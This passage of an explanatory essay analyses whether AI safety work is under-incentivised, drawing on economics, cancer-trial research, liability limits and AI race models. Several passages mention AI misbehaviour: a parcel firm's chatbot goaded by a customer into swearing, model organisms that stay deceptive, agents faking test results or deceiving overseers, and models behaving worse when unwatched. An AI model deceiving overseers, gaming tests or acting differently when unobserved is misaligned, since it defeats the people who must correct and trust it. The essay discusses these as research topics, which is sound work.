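# Incentives and the Value of AI Safety Work: Telling Under-Incentivised Work from Work Companies Already Fund

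## What the question asks

AI safety work is research, engineering or policy work meant to make severe harm from AI systems less likely. Companies that sell AI systems pay for some of it because customers want products that behave, scandals are expensive, and courts or regulators may take action against them. Other safety work earns nobody anything, at least not soon. People choosing careers in the field, and the donors and governments who fund it, disagree about whether they should therefore focus on the unrewarded work, and whether the work companies already pay for needs their help at all.

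Two jobs illustrate the difference. In the first, an engineer trains a customer-service chatbot not to insult people. The need for this is easy to see. In January 2024, a chatbot run by DPD, a British parcel firm, couldn't help a customer find a missing parcel, so he asked it to write a poem criticising the company and then to swear. It did both, and the exchange went viral (University of Sydney, 2026). DPD blamed a system update and said it had immediately switched off the AI element (Fortune, 2024).

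Another researcher studies a failure that no product on the market shows, such as a model that remains deceptive after training meant to stop it. She deliberately builds a small model with that fault, applies the usual safety techniques and checks whether it still deceives. Researchers call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expected companies to gain little from this kind of research. Customers and journalists do not ask for it, and publicity about deliberately misaligned systems might alarm people more than it reassures them.

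Now suppose that nobody rewards either job. That assumption is hard to maintain for the chatbot, because when it swears at customers, somebody posts the exchange within days and the firm then has a reason to pay for the fix. In the other case, no customer complains and the researcher takes a different job, so whoever has to deal with a deceptive system some years later does so without her findings. The missing reward determined only whether she produced those findings, which might have been just as useful to that person whether or not anyone had paid for them.

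### What counts as safety work

Not everyone would call the chatbot job safety work. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad conception of the field, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Work on bias, misinformation and privacy therefore counts alongside work on bioterrorism. They also describe a narrow conception, which they find in the practice of many researchers and organisations, in which the field is about catastrophic harm from future systems.

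This choice affects how much safety work appears to be funded. Customers, courts and newspapers mostly react to harms from existing products, so under the broad definition somebody will be willing to pay for a good deal of safety work. The narrow definition excludes much of that work, so what remains will almost inevitably look unfunded. "Severe harm" falls between the two. An insult is hardly a severe harm, and the chatbot job qualifies only because the same kind of training also makes a model less likely to give advice on committing crimes.

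### Commercial, reputational and legal incentives

An external incentive is a reward or penalty that other people attach to doing a task. Delaney and colleagues look at three that act on AI companies: usefulness, reputation and regulation. Slightly broader versions of these categories can be called commercial, reputational and legal incentives.

A commercial incentive works through a company's revenue and costs. For example, a self-driving car trained in dry conditions has to cope when it rains, or at least detect the problem and pull over. A firm whose cars do neither will not sell many. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used this example in 2020 in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, an interview about which safety problems industry will solve unprompted. He saw no chance that Uber,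 Google or Amazon would release products without thinking about whether they would still work when conditions change.

A reputational incentive works through standing with customers, recruits, peers or the public. DPD's viral chatbot is a clear example, and recruitment is a less obvious one. Delaney and colleagues suggest that most customers will barely notice progress in interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but that it may impress engineers a company hopes to hire. Reputation also motivates individual researchers, who want credit from their peers.

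Legal incentives come from courts, legislators and regulators. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Moffatt, about a policy the airline did not have. When Air Canada refused to honour the advice, he sued, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ruled, according to the University of Sydney, that a chatbot is part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for what the chatbot says. The ruling gives other firms a reason to check what their chatbots tell people.

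The boundaries between the three are loose. Damages and fines are costs, so commercial incentives, broadly defined, include legal exposure. Legal incentives are still worth naming separately, because a legislature can create them where no customer has asked for anything. Incentives can also discourage safety work. If a company can be shown to have known how its product might be unsafe, a court may more readily find it negligent when something goes wrong. Delaney and colleagues list this among the reasons a company might avoid model organisms.

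A person's own concern about the outcome is a different kind of motive, because it would move her even if nobody found out what she had done. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the values of staff and leaders may lead companies to do more safety research than they would from incentives alone, and they note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They leave values out of their analysis because they could not tell how these would affect which topics companies chose to research, and because they thought that profit might weigh more heavily as the stakes grew.

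It is hard to tell from outside whether a company does safety work out of concern or because it has an incentive to. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a podcast interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said that the company's safety work made its position harder still. In May his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told a Stanford audience that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). Both remarks can be true if some safety work is profitable and some is not. She then gave an example that looks unprofitable: telling a customer who wants a new model now that Anthropic will not release it until the security patching is finished. Even this example is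 ambiguous, because a botched release would have hurt the company too. Executives also have an interest in how their safety work looks, so neither remark is strong evidence about motives.

### Who has paid for it

In its early years, AI safety received little money from companies. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit funded by donations, and for close to a decade the people worried about AI's long-run risks worked almost alone. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the field then changed. Most academics regarded the subject as fringe until quite recently, although Stuart Russell opened a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. From the early 2010s DeepMind, and later OpenAI, offered researchers more money and freedom than universities could. Rising costs then gave companies a further advantage.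 Less than a decade ago a handful of specialised chips could train a language model, but a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000, and many researchers concluded that they had to work in industry to study the best systems. Around 2022 the companies began to sell products in earnest and tightened control over what their staff could publish. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research emerged as an alternative, funded mostly by donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct effort to where it does the most good. The best known of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

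### Two questions that sound like one

Once companies employ many of the field's researchers, two questions arise that people tend to confuse. Can safety work be worth doing when nobody outside rewards it? And does safety work that companies reward well still need more people? People who say "If it mattered, somebody would pay for it" are answering no to the first question, and people who say "The companies will do that anyway" are answering no to the second. The answers are independent, so someone could think that the study of deceptive models is worth doing and that the chatbot team needs more people, or that both are a poor use of a career.

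The most common mistake is to conclude that work is worth little because one more person would add little to it. Childhood vaccination shows why this does not follow. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, calls mass immunisation of children an extremely effective intervention. It then says that immunisation is less likely to be a top opportunity for new donors, because governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously.

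Critch adds that an area can be a productive place to work even if it doesn't need more ideas. He thought that further ideas about robustness would not especially help humanity survive, since industry had every reason to produce them. But he was happy for someone who cared about survival to take a job in robustness, because thinking hard about how a system stays safe in a changing world might teach them something about how a society stays safe.

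### Importance, tractability, neglectedness

Career advice usually raises both questions through a three-part test. Coefficient Giving devised the test, 80,000 Hours developed it further, and the charity evaluator GiveWell also uses it, according to Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary. The test compares problems by importance (how much better the world would be if people solved the problem), tractability (how much of the problem extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem receives now). 80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

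It looks like a checklist, but in its exact form it is a product of three ratios:

good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved per percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort per extra person)

The middle quantities cancel, leaving what the career-chooser wants to know. The first ratio is importance, the second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness. If one problem has 50 people working on it and another has 5,000, one more person raises the effort on the first by 2% and on the second by 0.02%. If the problems are otherwise equal, the newcomer does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. The reason is diminishing returns, since people take the best opportunities first and later arrivals find harder ones. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling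 of effort solves roughly the same amount of the problem.

Incentives affect the last ratio because it depends on how many people work on the problem, and many of them do so because somebody pays them. So 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* tells readers to ask whether markets, governments or people in general overlook a problem, and the more technical guide tells them to ask how likely someone else is to step in if they do not.

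The guide also warns that neglect is a good sign only when other people neglect a problem for bad reasons. Few institutes work directly on preventing the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think it is too hard. A bigger difficulty for AI is that much of the effort on a problem may be indirect, meaning that it comes from people pursuing something else, often profit. Most progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical researchers with other aims, and a company that trains its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may likewise be doing it to protect sales. 80,000 Hours usually leaves indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and lowers the tractability score instead, reasoning that for-profit firms will already have tried many of the promising approaches. Counting indirect effort under neglectedness also works, as long as the scorer is consistent. Someone who counts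 only donor-funded researchers and forgets to lower tractability will conclude that safety work is far more neglected than it is. Future effort is even harder to score, and 80,000 Hours says it has no general method for problems that will attract much more work later.

### The simple argument

Combine the headcount with what companies want, and a short argument comes out:

1. AI companies fund the safety work that pays them.
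2. The safety work that they fund gets done anyway, whether or not any particular person joins in.
3. A person who joins in therefore changes little.
4. Talented people who want to prevent severe harm should therefore go elsewhere.

Critch made the first part of this argument in his interview. He said that getting an AI system to do what its customer wants is "not going to be neglected because of how profitable it is", and that the work that will be neglected is "both hard and not profitable". He had just told people that the profitable areas can be a fine place to learn, and he did not go on to step 4.

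Step 1 assumes a fairly stable link between what pays and what companies do. *Judging in advance which safety work companies will do* covers whether outsiders can use that link to make predictions, and *What papers, staffing, money and benchmarks show* covers what companies have published and paid for. Step 2 depends on what "done" means, and *When a safety task is incentivised enough* sets the standard for it. Step 3 is about the difference one person makes. *What one more person adds when companies would do the work anyway* covers this, and its main example is human-feedback training, a safety technique that became a product technique. Step 4 depends on there being worthwhile work elsewhere. *Whether work without incentives can be worth doing* covers the value of unrewarded work, and *Credit, prestige and careers as incentives* covers how unrewarded it really is. The career advice is left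 to *Whether talented people should be encouraged to do it*, because it depends on all the other steps.

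## When a safety task is incentivised enough

A safety task is incentivised enough if existing incentives will get it done in the amount, direction, quality and time that society needs. It is under-incentivised if they fall short on any of these. A company can fund a task every year and still do too little of it, do the wrong part of it, do it badly or finish it too late. So the second step of the simple argument, that safety work which companies fund gets done anyway, can fail.

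### Where a company stops spending

Amount is the easiest of the four to quantify. Economists distinguish the private return on a piece of work, which goes to whoever pays for it, from the social return, which goes to everyone, including the payer. A profit-maximising company keeps spending until its marginal benefit (what one more dollar brings in) falls to its marginal cost (the dollar). Society does best if spending continues until everyone's combined marginal benefit from one more dollar falls to a dollar.

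Suppose, using invented figures, that spending x million dollars on a safety task brings the company 4√x million dollars in benefits and society 20√x million. The square root represents diminishing returns, since doubling the benefit takes four times the money. The company's marginal benefit is 2/√x, which falls to 1 at x = 4, so the company stops at $4 million, beyond which each extra dollar would return less than a dollar. Society's marginal benefit is 10/√x, which falls to 1 at x = 100, so the social optimum is $100 million.

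| Spending ($m) | Company receives | Company's profit | Society receives | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 80 | 64 |
| 100 | 40 | −60 | 200 | 100 |

The company doubles its money on the first $4 million, which is a strong incentive by most business standards, but it spends only 4% of what society needs. A fifth million would bring society about $4.7 million but the company only about $0.94 million, so the company won't spend it. If the company could keep twice as much of the benefit, it would quadruple its spending to $16 million and still be $84 million short.

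### Why companies keep so little of the benefit

The gap between the two curves is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that produces it. In 1959, the economist Richard Nelson argued that private funders will pay for too little basic science when its findings are worth more to society than to them. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave three reasons to expect too little private funding for invention in general. Research is risky, its funder can keep only part of its value, and people can reuse a finding without using it up. Arrow expected the shortfall to be greater for more basic research.

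Arrow's second reason concerns appropriability, meaning how much of the benefit of a piece of research its funder can keep. It is low when the finding is a public good, which many people can use at once and which is hard to stop anyone from using. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives the example of a trial of whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. No profit-seeking company would run it, because anyone could do the exercise without paying. Appropriability is much higher for drugs, because a patent lets one company charge for them. Even so, estimates collected in the paper suggest that drug companies generally keep only 2–20% of the social value of their inventions, so the one-fifth in the example above is at the top of the range.

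Product research also benefits companies that didn't pay for it. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes improvements that spill over to rival firms, which raises the return to society but not to the company that funded the research. An AI company that publishes a good way of detecting deceptive models is in this position, because it makes its rivals' customers safer and cannot charge for doing so. It could keep the method secret, but Arrow saw a drawback in that as well, since the more of a finding's value a firm captures, the less other people use the finding. That drawback is unusually large when any company's model could cause a catastrophe, because a secret method protects people only from the model of the company that has it.

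Not all economists accept that governments should fill the gap. A chapter in the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public support for research, but concludes that the evidence still favours the presumption that markets provide too little research. Companies can also spend too much on research when they gain mainly by beating a rival to a prize, because their private return can then exceed the social return. Such races matter a great deal for AI, although Budish and colleagues leave them out of their model.

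Taken strictly, nearly all research would fail the standard. In the model of Budish and colleagues, companies do less than society needs unless patents last forever, companies are no more impatient than society, and inventors capture the whole value of what they invent. No real task meets those conditions. Nobody can draw society's curve for a real safety task either, and Arrow thought that returns on research are hard to calculate even after the event. So a funder needs to know roughly how far a task falls short and on which count, since it is rarely useful to ask only whether it falls short.

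### Direction, quality and time

Getting the direction right means doing the most important parts of a task, which may not be the most profitable. Budish and colleagues compare two hypothetical products. One is a vaccine for 20-year-old men that prevents prostate cancer, which mostly affects men in their fifties or older. The other is a drug that extends the life of men with late-stage prostate cancer from six months to eight. The vaccine would do far more good, but companies would have to wait decades for proof that it works, so they may well choose the drug.

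Some work can be under-incentivised even in a field with plenty of money. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs*, a study of what cancer drugs cost and earn, cites a count of 4,006 randomised trials of cancer drugs in 2017, about half of all pharmaceutical trials. It suggests that high returns may have drawn too much investment into cancer at the expense of other diseases. If so, cancer research as a whole received too much investment even though cancer prevention received too little.

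In *What AI companies can do today to help*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky writes that making models behave as users usually intend can be important for commercial success, but "isn't necessarily good enough for the risks I worry about". A company could spend heavily on making its models polite and reliable, but little on making sure that a model that can hide its intentions behaves well.

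Quality depends on whether the finished work does its job. A clinical trial with too few patients, or a safety test that no model could fail, still appears as completed work in budget reports.

Time is about whether the work is ready when people need it. Karnofsky's example is security. A stolen model could be dangerous in itself, and he thinks protecting one against a well-resourced state might take years of preparation, well beyond what a company would normally do for commercial reasons. The incentives to steal models and to protect them will both grow as models improve. But a company that waits for the thefts to begin may start several years late, and spending more cannot make up the lost time.

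### Research that pays late: the cancer trials

It is hard to prove that companies avoid slow research, because nobody can count the projects they never started, and a field may be empty because scientists have no good ideas for it. Budish and colleagues addressed this problem by studying cancer research. Regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug lengthens life, so trials take longer when patients would live a long time without the drug. Survival time therefore predicts how long a company must wait between inventing a drug and selling it.

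Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show how large the difference can be. Cougar Biotechnology, a private firm, funded one, which tested a treatment for cancer that had spread. It took three years and followed patients for a median of 12.8 months. The National Cancer Institute, a public body, funded the other, which tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. It took 18 years and followed patients for a median of 9.1 years.

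A company has two reasons to dislike the 18-year trial. Drug companies usually file for a patent before trials start, and a US patent lasts 20 years, so a three-year trial leaves about 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves about two. The company may also be more impatient than society, and care less about profits in the distant future than society cares about patients then. Budish and colleagues compare two conditions, counting future years at a discount:

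- the company develops the drug if (protected years on the market) × (yearly profit) is at least the cost;
- society wants the drug if (all useful years) × (yearly value to society) is at least the cost.

A longer trial lowers both products, because society also prefers to have treatments sooner. But it lowers the company's faster.

The researchers matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patient survival records. The registry held nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread, who had a five-year survival rate of about 10%. It held just over 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, whose survival rate was about 70%. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

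Those counts are weak evidence by themselves, since early cancers might offer scientists less to work on. So the researchers looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where regulators routinely accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts survival. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains that this measurement is the patient's white blood cell count. Trials for the less deadly forms therefore don't need to last longer, and among these cancers longer survival was not associated with less research. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while the gains for other cancers were concentrated among the deadliest.

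This suggests that shorter waits bring more research, but long waits might deter society as much as they deter companies. A second comparison suggests otherwise, because long waits reduced privately funded trials more than publicly funded ones. All six drugs that US regulators had approved for preventing cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

The researchers used the blood cancers to estimate what patients with other cancers lost. Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, gives the figures for Americans diagnosed in 2003. They lost an estimated 1.07 life-years each on average, or 890,000 in total, which comes to $89 billion at $100,000 per life-year. Budish and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It assumes that other cancers would have responded to shorter trials as blood cancers did.

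*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a later study, found that company-sponsored trials in the world's least developed countries were mainly on breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer. Patients with some of these cancers survive for a long time, and the study concludes that its data contradict the finding of Budish and colleagues. This is weak evidence against them, because breast and prostate cancer are very common and companies could have good reason to study them even if long trials put them off.

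Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the shortfall came from patents and how much from impatience, which is a more serious limit here. AI companies do not typically wait for a regulator while a patent on a safety method runs down, so only the part due to impatience applies to them, and its size is unknown. The finding about surrogate endpoints may transfer better, because a model organism of deception also shortens the wait for results. But nobody knows whether it predicts the behaviour of later systems as well as a blood count predicts survival.

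### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

Legal liability should bring private and social returns closer together by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but only up to the amount they can pay. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, in which Anthropic releases a model and a criminal uses it for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so a lawsuit for the full amount would leave the company "well past the point of insolvency". He concluded that companies have little incentive to avoid such catastrophes if doing so costs them anything now.

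Baker thinks "little" is too strong and estimates the incentive. He assumes that claims of $400 billion would be enough to bankrupt a company of this size, since much of its value is goodwill. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, preventing it is worth $500 million to society ($5 trillion ÷ 10,000) and $40 million to the company ($400 billion ÷ 10,000). Baker is right that $40 million is a real incentive. But it would be the same for a $50 trillion disaster, because once claims are large enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care how much larger they get.

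How much the incentive gap reduces spending depends on how quickly returns diminish. When Baker assumes that each extra dollar buys less safety than the last, the company has less than a tenth of the incentive it should have, but it spends $13.3 million of the $35.2 million society would want, which is more than a third. In the square-root example, it had a fifth of the incentive and spent a twenty-fifth of the right amount. The size of the incentive gap alone is therefore a poor guide to how much work goes undone.

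Some disasters would cause more damage than any company could pay for. An article in Lawfare cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and calls AI firms' inability to cover damage on that scale their "judgment-proof problem". (*Whether work without incentives can be worth doing* considers compulsory insurance and shared liability as possible remedies.) Extinction is even harder to price. In remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh pointed out that it would destroy all future human welfare, most of which belongs to people not yet born. Those people cannot buy a safer product, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

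### What rivals do to a company's choice

So far the company has made its decision alone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that an unsafe system might cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

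When more firms join, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. One reason is an externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which presents a related model, assumes that a catastrophe would destroy what all the labs own, but that each lab counts only its own stake. With three equal labs, each ignores two-thirds of the damage to the industry that its speed makes more likely, as well as the damage to everyone else. Yet it receives the full benefit of improving its odds of winning. Budish and colleagues left out this race for a prize, which makes companies spend too much on speed.

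In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms keep racing even when there are so many of them that reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Asked why, Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out is still exposed to the others' mistakes, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a more extreme version of this result. If a company would suffer the same catastrophe whichever firm caused it, the size of the catastrophe does not affect when it chooses to deploy.

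More money does not reliably improve safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and makes it safer when there are few firms but riskier when there are many.

A firm can change the outcome by credibly committing to invest more in safety and move more slowly. If its rivals believe it, they slow down too, and every firm may end up better off. Making the commitment credible is difficult, because once the rivals have slowed down, the firm could win by breaking it.

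Gan is less hopeful about one company acting alone. In his calibrated example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe during that period would fall from 75% to 4.1%. If only one lab slows to the coordinated pace, the others slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit disappears. How much the others slow depends on the prize, and they might not slow at all.

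He also tries raising every lab's safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25% while the race continues. The probability of catastrophe then falls only to 53.6%. On these numbers, safety research would be far shorter of time than money. A company that quintupled its safety budget would still leave the task badly under-incentivised.

Gan presents the whole calibration as an illustration, so these percentages are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that half of the safety learning at the original pace needs no dedicated computing power and accumulates month by month, which helps to explain why delay does so much good in his model. Under other assumptions, slowing down can add risk because people spend longer with systems that are not yet safe. Even so, a company's incentive to do safety work depends partly on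 what its rivals do, so anyone who studies only that company's accounts will misjudge the incentive.

Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to keep a promise that rivals have not made. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race models predict such a condition, because a company far ahead loses little by pausing, while one with a rival close behind loses much more. A single case cannot confirm the models, and the company may have had other reasons as well.

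The earlier pledge was not a commitment in the economists' sense, because Anthropic could rewrite it. Karnofsky, who disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic and held equity in it, had argued that such promises should generally be non-binding because companies cannot predict the future well enough to bind themselves sensibly. He has a point about prediction, but a promise that a company can revise gives its rivals little reason to slow down.

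### When profit and safety coincide

Companies are less reckless than all of this may suggest, because unsafe products lose customers. A business that uses an AI agent to write software will drop a supplier whose agents fake test results, leak client records or ignore instructions. As companies hand more work to AI systems, customers and safety researchers may increasingly want the same thing, a system that does what people intend when nobody is checking. Small failures and catastrophic ones may also share causes. If the training that stops an agent from faking test results also stops it from deceiving its overseers about something more serious, companies that fund this training to win customers will also reduce the more serious risk.

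This argument explains why the company in the example spends $4 million rather than nothing, but it doesn't show that the company will go on to spend $100 million. For the company to spend that much, customers would have to pay for safety up to the point where society stops benefiting from more of it, and they usually pay only for safety that they can observe and that protects them personally. They will usually pay to fix a failure that happens weekly and annoys them, but not to prevent one that has never happened and would mostly harm strangers, unless the same fix covers both.

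Incentives can also grow. Karnofsky observes that if a company acts responsibly only to impress recruits and the public, enough of them must care about AI risk to make it worthwhile. If more people come to care, companies might do more, and a task that is under-incentivised today might not stay that way, although concern that arrives only after a disaster comes too late.

### Safety evaluations

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities, so that its developer can decide what safeguards it needs and whether to release it. Companies do not seem to ignore this task, and they have good reasons to pay for it. Regulators may demand evaluations, and a developer that finds a dangerous ability before release can avoid a scandal afterwards. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for January 2022 to July 2024. Nine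 of them (11%) were about safety evaluations, the fourth-largest share among eleven categories. This count is a rough measure, because it misses tests that companies run and never publish.

It is more doubtful whether incentives direct companies' testing at the right risks. Each company has reason to test its own model for dangers that people would blame on it. If harm arises from interactions between several companies' systems, no single company is clearly responsible, and Delaney and colleagues found no papers on safety in such interactions. Time is also a problem, because testing has to finish before release to be of much use, and each week of testing delays a company that is racing its competitors.

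Incentives do the most harm to the quality of safety work. A test gives a company information about its model and a result it can show to other people. If a model failure would hurt the company, accurate information is valuable and the company has reason to make the test hard. The information is worth less to the company when a failure would mostly hurt others, or would do more damage than the company could pay for. A pass is still worth just as much, because it clears the way for release and reassures regulators. In these cases, the company has reason to fund the test but also to make it easy to pass.

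This can happen without anyone cheating. Someone has to decide how long testers will spend trying to draw out a dangerous behaviour and what score should delay a release. Each decision has several defensible answers, and a team under pressure to ship can choose the convenient one in good faith. Karnofsky suggests it could help a lot if companies agreed in advance that certain evidence of safety is not good enough. They would then set the standard before they knew which result they needed.

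A maker of cancer drugs faces the same temptation, but the US Food and Drug Administration decides what counts as evidence that its drug works. If the agency accepts a quick measurement in place of survival, patients depend on that measurement to predict survival. An AI evaluation is also a quick measurement, used because nobody wants to wait for the harm itself. When the company that needs to pass also chooses the measurement, the amount it spends on evaluations doesn't show how well they would predict that harm.

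## Whether work without incentives can be worth doing

Even a well-funded safety task can turn out badly, as when a company pays for a test that its model is sure to pass. If nobody funds a task, people may doubt that it is worth doing at all, on the grounds that somebody would otherwise already be paying for it.

The doubt has its roots in finance. According to the efficient market hypothesis, nobody can reliably beat the stock market, because traders who notice a cheap share buy it until it is no longer cheap. johnswentworth, a writer on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss ideas, describes a broader version. Any easy way to gain a lot of money or status will already be gone, just as nobody finds a $100 bill on the floor of Grand Central Station at rush hour. LessWrong's *Efficient Market Hypothesis*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, lists one from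 July 2021 that applies the hypothesis to research. Step by step, the research version goes like this:

1. If a piece of research is valuable and feasible, whoever does it will gain money or credit.
2. Many capable people are looking for such gains.
3. They therefore find valuable, feasible research and do it quickly.
4. Nobody is doing this piece of research or paying for it.
5. So it is probably not valuable, or not feasible.

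Some research does work like this. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, researchers raced to apply it to every standard language task, and by mid-2019 they had tried the straightforward applications. Anyone who had an obvious idea for BERT a few years later should have assumed that somebody had already tried it.

But step 3 can fail even when the rewards are real. In 1963 Robert Gallager of MIT published a family of error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. The codes perform close to the theoretical limit, and telephone companies would have profited from them, yet engineers largely ignored them until 1996, when David MacKay and Radford Neal showed how good they were. Slow computers explain part of the delay, but probably not all of it.

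### Trials that no company will pay for

Step 1 is harder to defend, as old drugs show. Once a drug's patent has expired, a company that proves a new use for it has to share the sales with its rivals.

Dexamethasone is a steroid that doctors have prescribed for decades. In 2020 Oxford University used public money to run the RECOVERY trial, which compared about 2,100 hospital patients with COVID-19 who were given the drug with about 4,300 who received the usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41% of the others. A course of treatment cost a few pounds. The trial was worth running, but no manufacturer had a commercial reason to run it.

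Ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, was also long out of patent, and laboratory studies had suggested it might block some viruses. Its supporters thought researchers had overlooked it because nobody could profit from it. When public and charitable funders paid for large trials in COVID-19 patients, the trials found no meaningful benefit. These trials were worth running too, since they gave doctors a reason to stop prescribing the drug. The lack of profit was the same for both drugs, so it could not have shown which of them worked.

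### When a missing incentive is evidence

johnswentworth's principle is about windfalls for the person who finds them. It does not cover benefits that go to everyone else. A $100 bill disappears from the station floor within seconds, but litter can lie there all day, although every commuter would prefer it gone.

A missing incentive is evidence that work has low value when the potential buyers understand what the work would do and would keep most of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 valuable ideas and 100 worthless ones, and that funders mistakenly pay for 10 of the worthless ones. If buyers understand the ideas and keep most of the benefit, they might fund 90 of the valuable ones. That leaves 10 valuable and 90 worthless ideas unfunded, so an unfunded idea has a 10% chance of being valuable. If buyers cannot keep the benefit, they might fund 15 of the valuable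 ideas. Then 85 valuable and 90 worthless ideas go unfunded, and the chance is 49%, almost the same as the 50% chance for an idea picked at random from all 200.

Safety work falls at both ends of this range. At one end is a tool that stops coding agents from deleting customers' files. Customers know how much a lost file hurts them, so if nobody will buy the tool at a reasonable price, it probably doesn't work very well. At the other end, few buyers today could judge a method for detecting hidden intentions in systems that are still years away, and most of the people it would protect are not customers.

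A donor's refusal to fund work is often better evidence against it than a company's, because a donor does not need to keep any of the benefit. The evidence is still limited, because AI safety has few large donors, who know one another and may well share the same blind spots.

An idea isn't worth pursuing just because it is neglected. Even in the second case, more than half of the unfunded ideas are worthless, so someone has to judge them on their merits.

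### Producing a method and getting it used

A stronger objection to unrewarded work, which the arguments above don't answer, is that AI companies may not use the results. A company that saw no reason to fund a safety method may see no reason to use it either, and the method's inventor cannot make it do so. A trader who spots a mispriced share, by contrast, can correct the price almost alone. Hospitals took up dexamethasone quickly, but they had reasons to, because doctors wanted their patients to live and the drug was cheap. If no company uses a safety method, even sound research that earns citations will not make any system safer.

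The expected benefit of inventing a safety method is roughly a product:

expected benefit = (chance that it works) × (chance that companies use it in time) × (harm it prevents if they do)

If the second factor is close to zero, the other two hardly matter. The incentive to produce research can exist without the incentive to use it, and vice versa, so there are four combinations.

| | Companies have good reason to use it | Companies have little reason to use it |
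|---|---|---|
| Somebody has good reason to produce it | Human-feedback training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests | A proof that a very small neural network behaves safely, which earns its author a publication but does not extend to commercial models |
| Nobody has much reason to produce it | A cheap public test of whether a model behaves worse when it seems that nobody is watching, which each company would run but would rather a rival paid for | An expensive system that double-checks every step an AI agent takes, as protection against a failure nobody has yet seen |

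The argument from efficient research casts doubt on the whole bottom row, but the objection about use applies only to the right-hand column, which doesn't include the cheap public test. A researcher without commercial backing can do a lot of good by creating such a test, because companies will use it once it exists. The proof about small networks shows that a reward for the researcher doesn't guarantee that the work is worth doing, since academics give credit for what they admire.

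The formula also leaves out research that produces a warning, which can be useful even if no company adopts the research. If an experiment with a model organism shows that standard training fails to remove deception, regulators, customers and engineers may all start asking for something better. That demand can give companies an incentive to use later research, even if nobody wanted the original experiment.

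### The alignment tax

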